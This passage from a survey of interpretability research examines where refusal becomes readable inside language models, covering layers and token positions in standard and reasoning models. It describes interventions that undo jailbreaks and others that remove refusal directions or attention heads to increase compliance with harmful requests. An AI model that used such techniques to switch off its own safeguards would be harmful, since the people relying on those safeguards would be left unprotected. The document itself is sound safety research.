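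Each change alters one sparse autoencoder feature at one token. The method estimates which change would bring the probabilities for the first word of the reply closest to those of the refusal, then makes that change. It repeats the estimate after each change because the effect of one change can depend on those already made. In early layers of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, six to eight changes were enough on average to restore the first word of the refusal. At layer 7, the method succeeded with every jailbreak tested.

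Kumar and Ahuja then looked at which tokens the method had chosen at three depths in this model:

| Layer | Relative depth, depending on how counting starts | Tokens the method chose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9–13% | Mostly tokens of the user's request |
| 7 | 22–25% | No strong preference |
| 15 | 47–50% | Mostly tokens of the closing template |

Results for Gemma-2-2B were similar. At layer 15 of the Llama model, the method selected almost only punctuation, partly because the researchers classified every template token as punctuation. The tokens it still selected from the request were also mostly punctuation marks.

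The shift fits how attention carries information forward. In the early layers, information about the request is mostly at the request's tokens, so a change there can still influence everything that follows. By the middle layers, attention has copied what matters for the reply into the template tokens, so changing the original words has less effect. The Llama-2 experiments show the same shift from "bomb" to the opening bracket of the template.

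The template tokens also carry less varied information than the request does. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that, in four models, activations at the template token where the model chooses its reply vary along the equivalent of 9 to 15 dimensions. At tokens within the text, the equivalent is more than 33 dimensions in the three models for which the paper gives a comparison.

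Changing the activations of the request's tokens in an early layer is much like changing the request, because the remaining layers can compute the refusal from the changed version. A successful change at layer 3 therefore does not mean that a refusal signal is already present there. The choice of tokens shows which changes were most efficient but does not show which tokens the model needs. Kumar and Ahuja judged success mainly by the first word of the reply and acknowledge that this measure sometimes fails.

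### Side effects and compensation

A strong intervention can change a reply just by disrupting the model. Adding a direction too weakly may do nothing, while adding it too strongly can produce activations unlike any the model normally has, and the result may be nonsense. Li and colleagues had the same problem when they scaled weights too strongly. Patching copies activations that the model did produce, but combining two runs may still create a mixture that no prompt would produce.

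To check for disruption, Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the model still answered "True" or "False" after they removed features, and it always did. The removed features made up only 5.7% of the activation's length on average. These checks make general disruption unlikely, but a model can give well-formed answers for the wrong reason. Removing features mostly pushed the model towards "False", whether or not that was the correct answer. In a sample of 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True".

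Larger interventions don't always have larger effects. As Tiwari and colleagues removed more of the features near the top of both rankings, the share of changed answers rose, peaked at about 96 features and then fell. Removing the last features partly reversed the effect of removing the earlier ones. A test at only one strength could therefore miss an effect or understate it.

How researchers count refusals can also distort the result. When Khindkar and Povarova removed the component for dangerous content at layer 31, some replies changed from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". A list of refusal phrases might count these warnings as compliance, although they are still objections. The intervention changed how the objection was expressed, but a researcher who relied on the list could wrongly conclude that layer 31 determines whether the model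 refuses.

When an intervention has no effect, later layers may have compensated for it by changing their output in response to the missing signal. Redundant routes, by contrast, are already active in an ordinary run. Either could explain why Llama-2 still refused after the experimenters switched off the six heads. To distinguish them, the experimenters could record what the later layers add to the residual stream with and without the six heads. If those layers add the same refusal signal in both runs, the routes are redundant, and if they add more when the heads are off, they are compensating.

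## Models that reason before they answer

A model that answers immediately computes the first word of its reply at the last token of the prompt, so researchers can look for a refusal there. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which is often long. At the end of the prompt, it may be about to write "Okay" whether it will eventually refuse or comply. Describing where a refusal becomes readable therefore requires both a layer (such as layer 16 of 32) and a token position.

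### A grid of layers and positions

Each reasoning token passes through every layer. If a 32-layer model writes 500 tokens of reasoning, a researcher can choose from 16,000 activations for those tokens alone.

The model chooses each token only after a complete pass for the previous one. In a 32-layer model, by layer 10 of the 500th reasoning token, information may have gone through 500 complete passes, one for the prompt and 499 for earlier reasoning tokens, plus ten more layers. This is 500 × 32 + 10 = 16,010 layers in sequence. A signal at layer 10 is early within its own pass but may depend on a lot of earlier processing.

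Suppose a model's opening sentence varies from run to run and largely determines whether the model refuses. Separate probes might then give these AUCs (the numbers are invented):

| Position | Layer 4 of 32 | Layer 16 of 32 | Layer 28 of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| End of the opening sentence | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

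In the same model, a researcher would find a weak refusal signal at every layer when reading the end of the prompt, but a strong one halfway through the network when reading the end of the reasoning.

### How much the reasoning settles

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) used four open models to test whether a model's refusal depends on the particular reasoning it writes. Three were distilled, meaning they were trained mainly on text from larger reasoning models. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, also had reinforcement learning and explicit training to reason about safety rules.

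The researchers gave each model 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five replies for each chain. A language model scored each reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing compliance). The researchers then compared the standard deviation of all the scores for a prompt with the average standard deviation of scores among replies that followed the same chain.

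| Model | All replies to a prompt | Replies after the same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the reasoning reduces the variation in every model. But some reduction would occur even if the reasoning had no effect, because the standard deviation of a few scores tends to be smaller than that of many. Suppose every reply scores 0 or 1, and a prompt leads to compliance in 5% of runs whatever the reasoning. The standard deviation would average about 0.18 for 25 replies and 0.09 for five. The averages for the first three models are therefore weaker evidence than they look. The drop in GPT-OSS-20B is too large for this effect to explain.

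Individual prompts give clearer evidence. In one case, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to teach someone how to commit identity theft, and sampled ten replies after each of five chains of thought. The prompt was the same each time, but the chain of thought determined the score. All ten replies scored 0 after three of the chains and 1 after the other two.

### The effect of the opening sentence

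To find out where in the reasoning this happens, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts like the one about identity theft, where the outcome varied between chains but hardly at all within them. They cut each chain after its first sentence, its second and so on, and had the model complete it ten times from each cut. Most of the variation disappeared early in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, often after a single sentence, but it fell more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

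The researchers then supplied the opening sentence of the Llama model's reasoning. When it began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average score over 15 runs was 0.98. When it began with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the score was 0.00. The same two openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in the Qwen model distilled from the same DeepSeek model. In the printed examples, openings that describe a user making a request usually lead to refusal, and those that take up the task directly usually lead to compliance.

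The researchers changed the opening and kept the prompt the same, so the opening must have caused the difference. But they chose these prompts because their outcomes varied, so the result doesn't show that the first sentence decides most refusals. The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B may also have several causes. The researchers point out that the models differ in size as well as training. The prompts also differ, and the printed examples for GPT-OSS-20B are milder, such as a request for a post arguing that surrogacy should be banned.

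### Which layers the interventions favoured

Yamaguchi and colleagues calculated refusal directions at the template tokens that end the prompt and at all the reasoning tokens. For each set of tokens, they chose the layer whose direction, when removed, led to the most compliance with harmful requests while leaving most of the output coherent. The ranges in brackets allow for counting layers from 1 or from 0. They did not publish a curve of probe accuracy by layer.

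| Model | Layers | Direction from the end of the prompt | Direction from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 | 15 (47–50%) | 23 (72–75%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 28 | 17 (61–64%) | 21 (75–79%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 17 (47–50%) | 23 (64–67%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 15 (63–67%) | 19 (79–83%) |

In all four models, the best direction from the reasoning came from a later layer than the best direction from the prompt. Refusal may be readable before that layer, as with the layers that Arditi and colleagues chose. The two directions also generally had low cosine similarity. A probe trained at the end of the prompt may therefore fail on reasoning tokens even if they contain a strong refusal signal, so filling in the grid properly requires a separate probe for each cell.

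### Predicting the outcome from the first reasoning token

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that whether a model will refuse is often predictable before it reasons. They trained linear probes on the last layer of four models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, at the first token of the reasoning. The probes were trained to predict whether the final reply would be a refusal, as judged by a vote of four safety classifiers.

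The AUC was between 0.897 and 0.971 on harmful and harmless prompts combined. The researchers also report a range of 0.840 to 0.948, probably for each kind of prompt separately, since two of the combined scores lie above it. If so, the difference between harmful and harmless topics can't explain the result. The harmful prompts came from two collections with different refusal rates, but knowing only the collection would give an AUC of at most about 0.59.

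The signal that Ri and colleagues' probe detects could still come from the wording of the prompt. They compared the probe with a classifier given only the first word of the reasoning, and that classifier scored close to chance in three of the models and 0.601 in GPT-OSS-20B. This rules out the opening word as the source of the signal. Ruling out the prompt's wording would require training a text-only classifier on the prompts.

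The researchers also trained probes at 20 positions between the start and end of the user's request. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near the end. Part of this rise is unavoidable because attention runs only backwards, so activations early in the request cannot carry information about later words. All these readings come from the last layer, so they show the token at which the outcome becomes readable, but not the layer.

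### Does the outcome change during the reasoning?

Ri and colleagues also cut chains of thought short and made the models answer immediately. They sampled eight answers from each shortened chain. If a share q of those answers are refusals, the variation is:

variation = 4q(1 − q)

The result is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. After 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, which is about the result when 19 out of 20 answers match. The researchers conclude that later reasoning rarely changes the outcome.

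The measure can't establish this alone, because the variation would be 0 at both points if a model always refused when stopped at 20% and always complied when allowed to finish. A more direct test compared each prompt's majority outcome over 32 runs with reasoning on and 32 with it off. Reasoning left the majority outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt.

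These findings are compatible with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues. Across all their prompts, GPT-OSS-20B's outcomes varied little from run to run, so a probe at the start of the reasoning could predict many of them. The prompts in the opening-sentence experiments are exceptions whose outcomes did vary, and a probe can have a high overall AUC while predicting those outcomes poorly.

### Refusal scores along the chain of thought

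Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, used a single probe to track refusal from the first token of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In several models that often comply with harmful requests, the refusal score rose, stayed high through much of the reasoning, and then dropped sharply at the template tokens that close it. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Models that refuse more reliably showed little or no drop.

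The researchers interpret the high scores as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the probe may have been detecting a harmful topic during the reasoning. In its training data, all the refusals came from AdvBench and all the ordinary answers came from UltraChat, a set of everyday conversations, so harmful topics always went with refusals. The researchers also trained the probe on the final token of each sequence, and its scores may mean something different on tokens in the middle.

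There is some evidence that the drop in the probe's score affects whether the model refuses. Yin and colleagues found attention heads that lowered the score at the closing tokens, and switching off a small share of heads, selected for this effect, reduced the rate of harmful replies to below 10%. This doesn't show that the earlier high scores represented a decision to refuse.

At first sight, Ri and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They compared refused and answered prompts along the reasoning with this ratio, taken from the last layer:

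J = (distance between the two groups' averages)² / total variance within the groups

The ratio was high at the first token, low through the middle of the reasoning and high again at the end. Both patterns would appear if Yin and colleagues' probe mostly detected harm until the closing tokens. Refused and answered harmful prompts would then have similar scores in the middle of the reasoning and different scores at the end, when those of the answered prompts fell.

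The low values in the middle don't prove that information about the outcome disappears there, because J combines all the dimensions of the activation, as do the distances behind the "safety layers". Most chains may start with similar words and then diverge into different subjects, which would increase the variance within each group. J could then fall even if a linear probe still separated refused from answered prompts perfectly.

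### Varying the layer and the position together

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring refusal across both layers and token positions. They studied Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model that can run with reasoning on or off. At each layer, they calculated one direction from harmful and harmless prompts, and another from harmful prompts the model refused and harmful prompts it answered. They then measured how many test prompts scored above a threshold along each direction at different token positions.

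Harmful and harmless prompts were clearly separate across layers and positions, whether reasoning was on or off. With reasoning off, refused and answered prompts separated only in later layers, particularly at the token that ends the user's turn and inside the empty reasoning section that the template inserts. With reasoning on, their scores overlapped across the reasoning tokens.

The refusal comparison uses only harmful prompts, so the late signal can't come from the contrast between harmful and everyday topics. But the overlap when reasoning is on is hard to interpret, because Yan and colleagues averaged the scores of many reasoning tokens. If the outcome were readable only at a few of them, such as those in the last sentence, the average could hide it.

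### Comparisons with models that answer at once

At the end of the prompt, a probe can still detect the topic and estimate how likely a reasoning model is to refuse. It can't predict the random choices the model will make while it reasons, which limits how accurately it can predict a single run. For the identity-theft prompt, three of the five reasoning chains led to refusal. If that is the true rate, a probe at the end of the prompt can be right at most 60% of the time, while a probe at the end of the reasoning could be right almost every time.

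The limit is less severe for most prompts. If every reply scored 0 or 1, the best possible prediction from the prompt would have an error rate no higher than the standard deviation of the scores. For example, a prompt that leads to compliance in 10% of runs has a standard deviation of 0.3 and an error rate of 10%. By this rough calculation from Yamaguchi and colleagues' figures, the best possible predictions would have an average accuracy of at least 95% for GPT-OSS-20B and 77% for the distilled Qwen model. A real probe could do much worse, and intermediate scores make these limits less exact.

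The end of the prompt is a fair place to compare the layer at which a topic becomes readable in reasoning models and in models that answer at once. It is also a fair place to compare refusal if each prompt is labeled with its refusal rate over many runs. To compare predictions of a single reply, it is better to read the reasoning model at the last token before its reply and the other model at the end of the prompt, because each is then about to write the first word of its reply.

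Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, trained a probe on the last layer of the reasoning model QwQ-32B, at the token that ends its reasoning. They used 5,234 responses, of which a language model classed 2,728 (about 52%) as refusals. The probe was 89.19% accurate on test data, compared with about 52% for always predicting refusal. Accuracy was lower than the 99% plateaus that Collu and colleagues found in models without a chain of thought, but this gap is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning because Collu and colleagues' probes predicted source labels, which are easier to predict than refusal outcomes.

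Comparing one model with its reasoning on and off avoids differences in size and most differences in training. Each mode still needs its own outcome labels, because reasoning can change how the model replies. Yan and colleagues found that turning reasoning on in Qwen3-4B raised the share of harmful replies from 15.4% to 22.9%.

A probe at the end of the reasoning also needs a text-only baseline that reads the chain of thought as well as the prompt. In an example from Yamaguchi and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B ends its reasoning about a drug laboratory with the words "Must refuse." A single attention step could carry the word "refuse" to the next position, so a probe there might predict the outcome after one layer, even though the model would have needed many complete forward passes to produce that word.
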